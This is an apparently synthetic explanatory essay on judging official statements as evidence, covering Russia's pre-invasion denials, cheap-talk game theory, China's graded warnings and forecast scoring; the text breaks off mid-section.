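# How AI systems should weigh official statements as evidence of what states and companies do

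## What an official statement can and cannot show

An official statement is anything that a state body or a company says in its own name about its past acts, present policy or intentions, such as a ministry press release, a spokesman's briefing or a company's published commitment. Journalists, intelligence analysts and forecasters have long used such statements as evidence, and AI models now do so too when they answer questions about governments or estimate the chance of future events. Official statements are worth considering because the speaker usually knows more about the matter than the audience does, but they should be treated with care because the speaker also usually gains or loses by what the audience believes.

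### Russia's denials before the invasion of Ukraine

From November 2021 to February 2022, Russian officials repeatedly denied that Russia would invade Ukraine. FactCheck.org's *Russian Rhetoric Ahead of Attack Against Ukraine* lists the denials by date. On 28 November, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia "has never hatched, is not hatching and will never hatch" plans to attack anyone. On 19 January, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told CNN that Russia would not "attack, strike, invade, quote unquote, whatever Ukraine". On 16 February, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, opened a briefing by joking that she had been double-checking whether Russia was invading, then said "We're not invading!" (*Briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova*, 2022). A day later, the ministry told the American ambassador in a written reply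 that no invasion "is happening or being planned", and published the reply as *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022).

In the same week, Russia announced a pullback. The Defence Ministry's spokesman said on 15 February that units of the southern and western military districts had finished their tasks and were loading onto trains and lorries (quoted in Euromaidan Press, *Russia's Ministry of Defense reports partial troop withdrawal*, 2022).

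Commercial satellite images let outsiders compare these words with troop movements. The imaging company Maxar had said on 14 February that troops were leaving their staging areas for combat positions near the border, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Three days later, Reuters reported in *Images show Russian military activity near Ukraine still high* (2022) that some equipment had left and other equipment had arrived. The defence publisher Janes (2022) found that a large camp at Yelnya had been emptying since early February, with no sign of its troops at their home bases. An empty camp is equally consistent with a withdrawal and an advance, so outsiders also needed to know where the troops had gone.

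At a session of the OSCE, the European security organisation, on 18 February 2022, the United States estimated that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January (*85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council*, 2022). Ukraine's own estimate was 126,500 to 150,000. The American total included National Guard units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine, which may explain some of the gap. These counts were also official statements from governments with a stake in the matter. Ukraine's delegation added that Russia had announced a similar withdrawal in April 2021 but left hardware near the border. Russian tanks entered the Donbas region on 22 February, and the full-scale invasion began two days later.

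### Declared and revealed policy

Declared policy is what a state or company says its policy is. Revealed policy is the policy an observer can infer from its actions, such as its spending, deployments, enforcement and votes. In February 2022 Russia's declared policy was to hold exercises on its own soil and attack nobody, but its deployments suggested that it was preparing to invade Ukraine.

Actions need interpreting too. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed as many as 80,000 troops near Ukraine, by Ukrainian estimates, and did not invade. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how Volodymyr Zelensky's administration and French military intelligence believed until the 2022 invasion began that Russia was bluffing or would not dare. The French had a clear picture of the build-up, but they thought that conquering Ukraine would carry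 a "monstrous cost" and that Moscow had other options. British and American officials were worried less by the number of troops than by other details: units that stayed in Belarus after an exercise along with large stocks of ammunition, the supporting units that an invasion would need, and supplies of blood moving towards the border.

Economists have measured the gap between stated and actual exchange rate policies across most of the world. Until the late 1990s, most research on exchange rates relied on what each country's monetary authority told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) about its policy. Many authorities that claimed to let their currency float were trading in it so heavily that they kept it nearly fixed. Others fixed their currency without saying so. In *Classifying Exchange Rate Regimes*, Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2022) therefore ignore the official label and classify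 currencies by how much the exchange rate and the central bank's reserves move. At the centre of their group of fixed currencies, the rate moves by 0.59% a month and reserves by about 19% of the monetary base. For floating currencies, the rate moves by 1.51% and reserves by about 5%.

The method fails when neither the exchange rate nor the reserves move, because behaviour alone then doesn't show what the central bank would do under pressure. After two rounds of sorting, 1,527 country-years remained unclassified for this reason. Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger classified most of these by checking whether the rate had stayed exactly the same, or whether the IMF listed the currency as fixed and it had barely moved. They also found that declared and actual regimes have gradually converged, so the degree of distrust in official statements that suited the 1990s would be too great now.

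### How far a statement should move a belief

A statement is evidence for a claim only so far as the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the statement if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the basic rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

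new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a government will cut a certain subsidy, and then the finance minister promises the cut. If 90% of governments that will make such a cut promise it first, and 60% of those that won't also promise it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 0.64, or a probability of about 39%.

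Of 100 such governments, 30 will cut the subsidy and 70 will not. Of the 30 that will, 27 promise to cut it, but so do 42 of the other 70, so only 27 of the 69 promises (39%) are kept. Of the 31 governments that make no promise, 3 (about 10%) cut the subsidy. When nearly everyone who means to act says so, a promise is only weak evidence of action, and silence is stronger evidence of inaction.

Russia's denials had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a government with no plan to invade would deny having one, and so would a government that hoped to keep some surprise. If the chance of a denial was 99% in the first case and 95% in the second, the ratio in favour of peace is 1.04. These figures are assumptions, but it is hard to think of a plausible pair that differ much. On 12 December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion in 2022 at 35%, according to Metaculus'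 *Ukraine Conflict* (2022). With a ratio of 1.04, a new denial should have raised their estimate of the chance of no invasion from 65% to 66%.

Other sentences from the same officials deserved more weight. The written reply of 17 February denied any planned invasion, but it also warned that without firm security guarantees Moscow would have to respond with "military-technical measures". A government content to leave things as they were had less reason to write that. On 21 February Vladimir Putin said that Russia had "every right to respond" to the threats it saw, and that it would. Each claim has its own evidential weight, so a single document can contain some sentences that are worth almost nothing as evidence and others that are worth a lot.

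The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 65% on 12 February to 75% on 19 February, the week of the announced pullback, Zakharova's joke and the written denial. The odds rose from about 1.9 to 3, a factor of roughly 1.6, so the forecasters treated the week's news as a whole as evidence for an invasion.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists distinguish between two kinds of message to explain why some statements are stronger evidence than others. A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it binds nobody, and the audience can't check it at the time. A denial of secret intentions fits this description well, but the announcement that particular units were boarding trains fits it less well, because observers could check it by satellite within days.

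A costly signal is a statement or act that places a greater burden on someone who does not mean it than on someone who does. At the meeting of 18 February, which Russia did not attend, the United States asked Russia to host a visit with a helicopter flight over the area and to let inspectors confirm that the troops had gone home. Agreeing would have exposed preparations for an attack, but would have done little harm to a state that was really withdrawing. Expense alone does not make an act a costly signal. Keeping well over 100,000 soldiers near a border costs much the same whether the government means to invade or only to frighten, which is part of why the build-up alone did not convince everyone that Russia would invade.

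### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 50 promises, about 35 of them should come true. If only 20 do, the forecaster trusted the promises too much.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus' 65% on 12 February scores (1 − 0.65)², or 0.12. The 36% on the prediction market Manifold two days later, as reported by the blog Astral Codex Ten, scores 0.41. One event is not enough to rank two forecasters, but the score becomes informative over many questions. Astral Codex Ten also called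 for more similar wording across markets so that readers could compare them.

### Why the problem is pressing for AI models

Official statements reach language models through their training data and through the documents they retrieve while answering. Ministries and companies write much of the available text about their own conduct, and news outlets repeat it. Chupilkin (2026) notes in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* that people increasingly turn to chatbots for news and explanations of world events. Chupilkin also suggests that wartime narratives could reach the models because each side spreads its account into many languages, and some of that text may enter the training data.

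A model can become overconfident if it counts repeated reports of one statement as separate evidence. Suppose it retrieves five news stories about the minister's promise to cut the subsidy and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each. Its estimate climbs from 30% to about 76%. The estimate should still be 39%, because the five stories confirm that the minister made the promise but add no evidence that the cut will happen beyond the promise itself.

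*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only what was known at each point, and found that they often looked past rhetoric to incentives and material constraints. That is a good habit, but experts who shared it still misjudged the likelihood of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed forecasts from the months before the invasion and found that most of the experts who thought it unlikely had reasoned from its enormous cost to Russia. They were right about the cost but underestimated how much risk the Russian leadership would accept and how badly it could misjudge its chances. Having set aside the Kremlin's statements, these experts relied on their existing view of the Kremlin, which was wrong.

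### Credulity and blanket cynicism

A forecaster can give an official statement too much weight or too little. Credulity means assuming that a speaker would rarely make a statement if it were false. Blanket cynicism means heavily discounting every official statement, regardless of who is speaking and what they would lose by saying something false. A cynic may ignore the statement or take it as evidence that the opposite is true.

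Both habits affect the Brier score. In the subsidy example, 69 governments make the promise and 27 keep it. The table gives the average score over those 69 cases for four ways of responding.

| Response to the promise | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it | 90% | 0.50 |
| Applies the likelihood ratio | 39% | 0.24 |
| Ignores it | 30% | 0.25 |
| Takes it for a lie | 10% | 0.32 |

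The credulous forecaster does worst, and would do better by answering 50% every time. Ignoring the promise makes almost no difference to the score here, so cynicism can pass for good judgement among people who mostly hear promises that are easy to make. Ignoring a statement does more harm when the statement is strong evidence. Suppose the minister puts the cut into a signed agreement with lenders, and that 90% of governments that will make the cut would go that far, but only 10% of those that will not. The ratio is then 9 and the correct forecast is 79%, which gives an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.41 for a cynic who stays at 30%.

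Some of the best public warnings of the war in 2022 were official statements. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack and that Kyiv would be a target. American officials had got dates wrong before then. By Gustafson and colleagues' account, they had thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden had told allies that one could come on 16 February. But the American claims named a target and a period of days, so anyone could soon see whether they were wrong, and outsiders could already compare the reported build-up with commercial satellite images. Someone who discounted all governments equally would have learned nothing from either these warnings or Peskov's denials.

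## Establish what was said, by whom and with what authority

Most official statements are vaguer than Biden's warning of 18 February 2022, so a forecaster first has to turn them into claims that could prove true or false. This means splitting long documents into separate claims, then deciding what type of statement each one is, reading its exact words, and finding out whether the speaker can commit the institution.

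### Types of statement

| Type | Example | What would make it true | When anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a past fact | "Our troops have left the border" | It happened | At once, if records or images exist |
| Description of present policy | "We let our currency float" | The speaker's conduct fits it | After some months of conduct |
| Promise | "We will cut the subsidy by June" | The speaker does it in time | At the deadline |
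| Threat | "If you cross this line, we will respond" | The speaker would act if the other side crossed | Only if the other side crosses |
| Target | "We aim to halve emissions by 2035" | The speaker is really trying to get there | Partly along the way, from spending and rules |
| Forecast | "Inflation will fall to 2% next year" | It happens, whoever causes it | On the date |
| Denial | "We have no plan to invade" | No plan exists on that day | Often only after later events or leaks |

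A promise without a deadline never clearly fails, so the forecaster should note the missing date and choose a date by which to judge it. A government that announces a target is claiming both that it has adopted the target and that it will reach it, and the first claim can be true when the second is false. Official statistics describe what has already happened, and they can be wrong because of poor measurement as well as deceit.

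Denials are usually about the present. A week before Russia invaded Ukraine, its Foreign Ministry denied in writing that an invasion was planned. The invasion showed that the denial was false, because an operation of that size takes more than a week to prepare. The same denial a year earlier would have been harder to judge, since Russia might not yet have had a plan.

### Conditions, deadlines and verbs

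The verb shows how much the speaker has committed to. A minister who says the government "will" do something has made a promise. "Aims to" and "intends to" describe a state of mind, so they remain true even if nothing results. "Is considering" is true once someone has looked at the idea.

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with the chip maker NVIDIA, under which NVIDIA "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as each gigawatt of computing capacity comes into use. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chip maker Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI* stated flatly that NVIDIA will invest the full sum. Any smaller investment would also fit the original wording. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), a system for marking up politicians' speech, treats "up to" as a hedge for this reason.

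Conditions are easier to omit than verbs because they often come in a separate clause. On 2 September 2025, Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, announced that Belgium would recognise Palestine at that month's UN session. He added that the formal step, a royal decree, would come only once the last Israeli hostage had been released and Hamas had no part in governing. Agence Europe's headline, *Belgium to recognise State of Palestine at UN General Assembly*, reported the planned recognition but left out the conditions, which appeared in the article's first paragraph.

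Later that month Prime Minister Bart De Wever told a UN conference that Belgium was sending a "strong political and diplomatic signal". According to Belga News Agency's *Belgium backs Palestinian state recognition but warns against rewarding Hamas*, De Wever added Palestinian elections to the two earlier conditions for legal recognition. In 2026 Prévot said that Hamas had released the hostages but still had a role in government, so Belgium was not ready for full recognition (Belga News Agency's *Belgium says conditions not yet met to formally recognise Palestine*).

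Suppose a forecaster had to say in early September whether Belgium would recognise Palestine by the end of 2025. The answer turned out to be yes if a declaration at the UN counted, but no if the question required a decree. Someone who had read only the headline would have given both versions the same high probability.

A language model can make the same mistake when it summarises a document, and one dropped a hedge this way when forecasting a strike in Nigeria. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist that would catch many such errors. The checklist covers, among other things, whether the summary presents a conditional claim as certain, whether it leaves out words such as "may", and whether it still attributes each claim to the right person. A forecasting model could check its own notes against this list before making an estimate.

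### Who is speaking

Statements from different parts of an institution commit it to different degrees. A rough order, from most binding to least, is:

1. a law or decree in force
2. a formal decision, such as a cabinet resolution
3. a minister or chief executive speaking in that role
4. a spokesman
5. an unnamed official

A company's signed contract corresponds to a state's decree, and its board resolution to a cabinet resolution. A letter of intent, such as NVIDIA's, ranks below a contract.

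Belgium's statements on Palestine came from nearly every level on this list. The federal government had agreed in principle, and the prime minister and foreign minister had spoken, but there was no decree. An unnamed Belgian official told The Times of Israel's *Belgian FM* that at the UN the country would announce "its political commitment to recognise Palestine". That official ranked lowest but described the step more precisely than the headline did. A speaker's rank shows how far their words bind the institution, but it is much weaker evidence that those words are accurate.

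### China's graded warnings

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) studies the warnings that Beijing issued in crises from 1961 to 2004 and sorts them into three parallel rankings, each with the most authoritative source at the top.

| Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily*, the party newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
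| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| Minister or head of a party department | Foreign Ministry spokesman's statement | "Observer" article |
| Provincial governor or party chief | Remark at a Foreign Ministry briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

The wording of China's warnings has its own scale of severity. Near the bottom, China accuses an opponent of "playing with fire". It then says that it has shown restraint, that this should not be taken for weakness, and that it "cannot stand idly by". Further up, it warns that "China's forbearance has limits" and that the opponent "will meet the punishment it deserves". Near the top, it says "do not complain later that we did not give you clear warning" and announces that it is "forced to counterattack". Godwin and Miller point out that Washington has a similar scale, from "no option has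 been taken off the table" to having "no other option but military force".

In China's border crisis with Vietnam, the rank of the Chinese speakers and the strength of their language rose over seven months. Regional officials protested in July 1978, and a vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August. The Foreign Ministry began to protest in its own name in late October, and on 7 November it warned Vietnam not to mistake restraint for weakness. Three days later *People's Daily* asked in an editorial, "How far will you go?" On 25 December the paper declared in another editorial that Vietnam had "gone far enough" and told it not to complain later that it had not been warned. China attacked eight weeks later, on 17 February 1979, and issued a government statement the same day.

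Godwin and Miller read the November editorial as a sign that Beijing was prepared to use force, and the December one as a sign that it had decided to. They made these judgements knowing how the crisis ended. But an analyst at the time could have seen that each editorial came just after a setback for China in the wider dispute. In November Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and in December it launched a full-scale assault on Cambodia.

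China also issued escalating warnings before its other major uses of force: in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and in the Soviet border clashes of 1968–69. It escalated its warnings without going to war during the American build-up in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 and in four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004. The 1999 warnings, issued after Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", were the strongest since the Cold War. They came from the party leader, the defence minister and the top generals, and *People's Daily* ran ten commentator articles. The warnings subsided in mid-September, after President Clinton reaffirmed the American "one-China" policy and Taiwan's bid for a UN seat failed.

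That outcome doesn't show that Beijing was bluffing. The warnings were threats, and China largely got what it wanted, so nobody learned what it would have done otherwise. In 1995, the United States let Taiwan's president visit despite China's warning of "grave consequences." China then postponed talks with Taiwan and held missile tests and military exercises over the following months. "Grave consequences" was vague enough to cover all of this, and a forecaster who had read it as a threat of war would have been wrong.

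As with the subsidy promises, silence is stronger evidence that China won't attack than a warning is that it will. China has usually warned before a major attack, but it has also warned in crises that ended peacefully. Godwin and Miller chose their cases to show how the system works, so the share of those warnings that ended in war is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate. They also found that China signals more systematically when it sees a major threat, so silence is weaker evidence that a small clash won't happen.

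Godwin and Miller advise analysts to give more weight to the source than to the phrase, because low-level writers use much of the same vocabulary as authoritative ones. In October 2020 *People's Daily* told Taiwan not to say that it had not been informed in advance. The newspaper had used this expression the day before the war with India in 1962, as Jo notes in *If War Breaks Out, It's All Because of 'Independence'*, but no war followed in 2020.

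An even clearer case came in May 2021, when Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-run *Global Times*, tweeted that Chinese missiles would probably hit Australian bases if Australian troops came to fight in the Taiwan Strait. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) judged this very unlikely to be an official threat. Hu did not speak for the government, other Chinese outlets did not take up the message, and the Defence Ministry's spokesman criticised Australia that month without threatening it. RAND also recommends looking beyond statements to economic pressure, troop movements, exercises and weapons tests.

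Rankings go out of date as institutions change. In August 1999, an "Observer" article appeared for the first time since the 1960s. Godwin and Miller call it "highly authoritative", although their own table ranks the format below commentator articles. In November 2025, *People's Daily* published four hostile articles in nine days after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, as Sim reported in *China’s People’s Daily goes into anti-Takaichi overdrive, warning of Japan’s ‘demise’*. The fourth appeared under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", which Global Taiwan Institute's *The PRC’s Diplomatic Offensive Against Japan Over Taiwan* (2025) treats as a sign of the party's official position.

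The rest of that dispute followed the older pattern. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised Takaichi on 10 November, China's ambassador wrote to the UN on 21 November, and the foreign minister said on 23 November that Takaichi had "crossed a red line". The most violent language came earlier and from a less senior official, the consul general in Osaka, whose post about cutting off a "dirty neck" soon disappeared. The state broadcaster CCTV explained one of the signals to its readers in a commentary. A vice foreign minister had protested to Japan "on instructions", and an expert quoted in the commentary said this meant that the vice minister was conveying the position of someone more senior.

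### Second-hand claims about what an institution thinks

Forecasters also hear claims about an institution's views that the institution has not made in its own name. For example, a campaigner for export controls on AI chips might say that a trade ministry "privately agrees with us". The campaigner may well know more about the ministry than the forecaster does, but there are several reasons to expect exaggeration.

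The claim can come out too strong even if nobody lies. The officials whom the campaigner knows probably agree with the campaigner more than their colleagues do, since they often met through shared views or a shared background. Those officials also gain by sounding sympathetic, because it keeps a useful contact friendly and takes little effort. The campaigner can raise money and recruit staff more easily if the ministry seems open to persuasion.

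Suppose the campaigner would report agreement 90% of the time if the ministry agreed and 50% of the time if it did not, and would otherwise report disagreement. A report of agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises a 40% estimate that the ministry agrees to about 55%. A report of disagreement is five times as likely if the ministry disagrees as if it agrees (0.5 / 0.1), so it cuts the same 40% estimate to about 12%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a report that is unwelcome to the campaigner deserves more weight. It still needs some discounting, because a campaigner may exaggerate one institution's hostility to win favour with its rival or to vindicate an earlier prediction.

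The best remedy for a vague claim of official support is to ask who said what, and when. "The ministry is on our side" may turn out to mean that a junior official called a proposal interesting. The forecaster can classify and rank that remark like any other statement. It also matters whether the official has any say in the decision, because a ministry with many sympathetic officials may still do nothing if the minister is opposed.

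### Using language models to sort statements

In early work on this step, researchers had language models interpret US policy announcements on Russia from 1993 to 2016. More recently, *MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits government web pages into single statements or actions and labels each one. One label gives the policy's stage (pure intention, preliminary planning, imminent action, ongoing or completed), and another gives the speaker's level, from head of state down to bodies outside government.

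Ma and colleagues compared the system's labels with those of three doctoral students on 356 items about China policy. When a single prompt asked for every label at once, the model got the stage right 61% of the time and the speaker's level right 64.5% of the time. Asking for each label separately raised these figures to 65% and 72.5%. Most of the improvement came from letting the model reason in ordinary prose before a second request turned its answer into a label, which raised accuracy to 93% for both.

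The labels also show how often governments state an intention without reporting any action. In American texts about China from 2017 to 2024, 46% of the items were pure intentions and 49% described ongoing or completed policies. In New Zealand's texts, 69% were ongoing or completed. "Completed" means the government described the policy as complete, so the labels can't show whether that was true.

Researchers are also building larger collections of speeches for this work. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) covers American secretaries of state, and *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (2026) covers the Kremlin and the Russian Foreign Ministry. The Russian collection records the date and speaker of each text and includes Russian and English versions, so a model can check the original wording when the translation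 may have dropped a hedge.

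## Ask what the speaker gains from being believed

Once a forecaster knows exactly what an official said, the next step is to ask what the speaker wants the audience to do, and whether the speaker would want it whatever the truth was. Suppose a government is fighting a wildfire and asks its neighbours for help. It says that the fire is in the north, that it is very large, and that no official was negligent. All three claims are easy to make, whether true or false. But the government wants the neighbours' planes to go where the fire is, so it has no reason to lie about the location. It may want the fire to sound somewhat larger than it is, in case the neighbours send too little help. It would deny negligence whether or not there had been any. The forecaster should therefore give a lot of weight to the stated location, some to the size, and almost none to the denial.

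Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make the same distinction with a job applicant. An employer has one demanding job and one easy one, and only the applicant knows how able she is. If she would enjoy the demanding job only if she could do it well, the employer can simply ask her. If she wants it regardless of her ability because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her answer. In a middle case, she would like to seem a little more able than she is, but not so able that she ends up in a job she can't handle.

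### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a costless message can convey in that middle case. A sender knows the state of the world, a number ω between 0 and 1, which could be the size of the fire. A receiver doesn't know ω, hears the sender's message and chooses an action a, such as how much help to send. The receiver wants a to equal ω, but the sender wants it to equal ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. In the standard case every value of ω is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wanted:

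receiver's loss = (a − ω)²

sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

A government with a bias of 0.1 wants its neighbours to think a fire is 0.1 larger than it is, so they can't trust its exact figures. If they believed whatever number they heard, the government would report a fire of size 0.5 as 0.6. If they learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7, and so on without end. Vaguer statements can still be credible, because the only lie available may exaggerate the fire more than the government wants.

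Say that the government uses only the words "small" and "large", and calls a fire large when it exceeds some cut-off t. Neighbours who hear "small" know only that ω is between 0 and t, so they do best to send the midpoint, t/2. If they hear "large", they send (1 + t)/2. A government whose fire is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, or else governments just to one side of it would switch. The amount it wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

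t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off between "small" and "large" is 0.3. A report of "small" brings help of 0.15, and a report of "large" brings 0.65. A government with a fire of size 0.2 wants help of 0.3. It tells the truth because that gets it 0.15 too little, while exaggerating would get it 0.35 too much.

A third word would not work. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. At b = 0.25, even two intervals don't fit, because the upper one would have to be longer than the lower one by 1. When b is 0.25 or more, statements that carry no penalty for lying convey nothing.

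*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to test language models and calculates how many messages a receiver can tell apart at several levels of bias. The table adds the receiver's average squared error, which follows from the lengths of the intervals.

| Bias b | Messages the receiver can tell apart | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
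| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 |

Forecasters can take two useful habits from the model, even though nobody can measure a real ministry's bias on this scale. One is to read a precise figure from a biased speaker as a vague one, so that "41,250 hectares" means little more than "large". The other is to give more weight to a report that is unwelcome to the speaker. At b = 0.1, a report of "small" narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "large".

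Exact figures are more useful when something limits exaggeration, such as accounting rules with penalties. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows that a rational listener can then subtract a predictable bias, so an inflated report need not deceive anyone. In the same setting, a literally true report can mislead a listener who expects inflation and marks the figure down.

### Babbling

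Game theorists call a speaker's words "babbling" when they have no connection to the truth. If speakers want the audience to believe a claim whether or not it is true, they will say whatever produces that belief. The statement is then equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement isn't evidence either way. Russia's denials before the 2022 invasion came close to babbling.

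Babbling can also happen when interests agree. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and if the words are random, the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin accept that this is always a consistent outcome, but find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They say people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A neighbouring state that ignored all official statements instead of asking that question might send its planes to the wrong end of the country.

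Hasani Balyani and colleagues also note that volunteers in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the theory predicts, even in its most informative equilibrium. A biased speaker's statement may therefore have a ratio somewhat above 1, even if the speaker loses nothing by making it. But the volunteers were playing for small stakes, so their honesty is weak evidence about a government preparing for war.

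### Repeated dealings

A government that deals with the same partners for years has more to lose from a lie, because they will be less likely to believe what it says next. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses Crawford and Sobel's game when the same sender and receiver play it repeatedly and care almost as much about the future as the present. At best, the receiver can reduce its average squared error to about 0.017, however far apart the two sides' interests are, compared with 0.083 when talk conveys nothing. In the best arrangements, the sender tells the truth and the receiver moves part of the way towards what the sender wants.

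A forecaster can look for a continuing relationship between the speaker and its audience. A finance ministry that borrows every month has a reason to give lenders sound figures. That reason weakens if the lenders could never discover a lie, if the minister is about to leave office, or if one successful lie would gain more than years of trust. In February 2022 Russia was about to wreck its relations with most of the countries listening to its denials, so losing their trust as well would do it little further harm.

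A bad reputation can also last too long. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet repeatedly and can make a sacrifice to send a reassurance. If a reassurance publicly fails, later listeners grow more sceptical, and conflicts can last longer even between groups that would both prefer peace. A forecaster who distrusts a government because of an old lie should check whether the people and incentives behind it are still in place.

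### Several audiences

Most official statements reach more than one audience, and the speaker may gain from having those audiences believe opposite things. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm that faces both a credit rating agency and a trade union. The firm always wants the agency to think it is strong and the union to think it is weak, so that the union will ask for less. Neither audience would learn anything from talking with the firm privately, but a public statement may be honest.

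A second audience helps make a statement informative only if the balance of the speaker's interests changes with the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm that publicly calls itself strong gets a good credit rating but then has to pay higher wages. A strong firm has large plans to borrow, so the rating is worth 5 to it and the higher wages would cost it 3. It gains 2 by calling itself strong. A weak firm borrows little, so the rating is worth only 2 to it, while the higher wages would cost it 4. It is better off by 2 if it calls itself weak, so both types tell the truth. If the rating were worth 5 to both types and the higher wages cost both 3, both would claim to be strong and nobody would learn anything from the statement.

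An extra audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if diplomats negotiated treaties entirely in public, they might say nothing of substance, because each would be performing for voters at home. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite Katagiri and Min's study of documents from the Cold War crisis over Berlin, which found that elites often considered private statements more credible than public ones. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found in the laboratory that adding a second audience changed what senders told the first.

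Forecasters rarely hear private conversations, but they can compare what a speaker tells different groups. Suppose an AI company tells investors that its product will replace most accountants and tells regulators that it is an ordinary office tool. Each claim suits its audience, so neither deserves much weight. A single published estimate that both groups will read deserves more.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

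If a statement seems to hurt the speaker, the listener may infer that the speaker made it only because it is true. A tobacco company that wanted to sell cigarettes would hardly invent a health risk. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, sets three conditions for it. The speaker must really have made the statement, the statement must really harm the speaker in a way that bears on its reliability, and the listener must know enough context to judge that harm.

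Harm to the speaker is the hardest condition to check, because an apparent admission may help the speaker with another audience. Suppose a defence ministry says that its army is short of ammunition. This could encourage an enemy, but it could also sway the parliament that sets the ministry's budget, so a ministry with plenty of ammunition might say the same. If the chance of the complaint is 80% when there is a shortage and 50% when there isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. A reader who considered only the enemy might have put the second figure at 5% and calculated a ratio of 16.

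Suppose the same ministry admits that it lost track of a tenth of its ammunition. The admission would embarrass it in front of parliament and the enemy, and it's hard to think of anyone who would reward it. If 20% of ministries that had lost ammunition would admit it, and 1% of those that hadn't would say the same, the likelihood ratio is 20. But a ministry may admit a small failing to hide a larger one. Loi mentions the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to persuaders to acknowledge a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences take the concession as a sign of honesty.

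A forecaster can test an apparent admission by listing who is likely to hear it, working out what each audience would do if they believed it, and asking whether the speaker would welcome any of those reactions. An AI company's warning that its own technology is dangerous might put off customers, but it might also impress investors with the technology's power or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. These motives don't make the warning false, and Loi points out that a persuasive purpose does not by itself remove a statement's value as evidence. But they make the company more likely to give the warning even if the danger is slight, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

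The forecaster also has to know what the speaker would normally say. Loi wants forecasters to base this expectation on the speaker's record and published commitments, and warns that stereotypes would lead them to discount honest speakers. Loi separates doubts about whether a source said something from doubts about the argument itself. The chat models in Loi's audits sometimes confused the two.

### A rational model of vigilance

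Psychologists use the word vigilance for adjusting belief in what people say to their competence, intentions and incentives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, turned the part about intentions and incentives into a calculation. It starts with a speaker who wants a listener to take some action a. The speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

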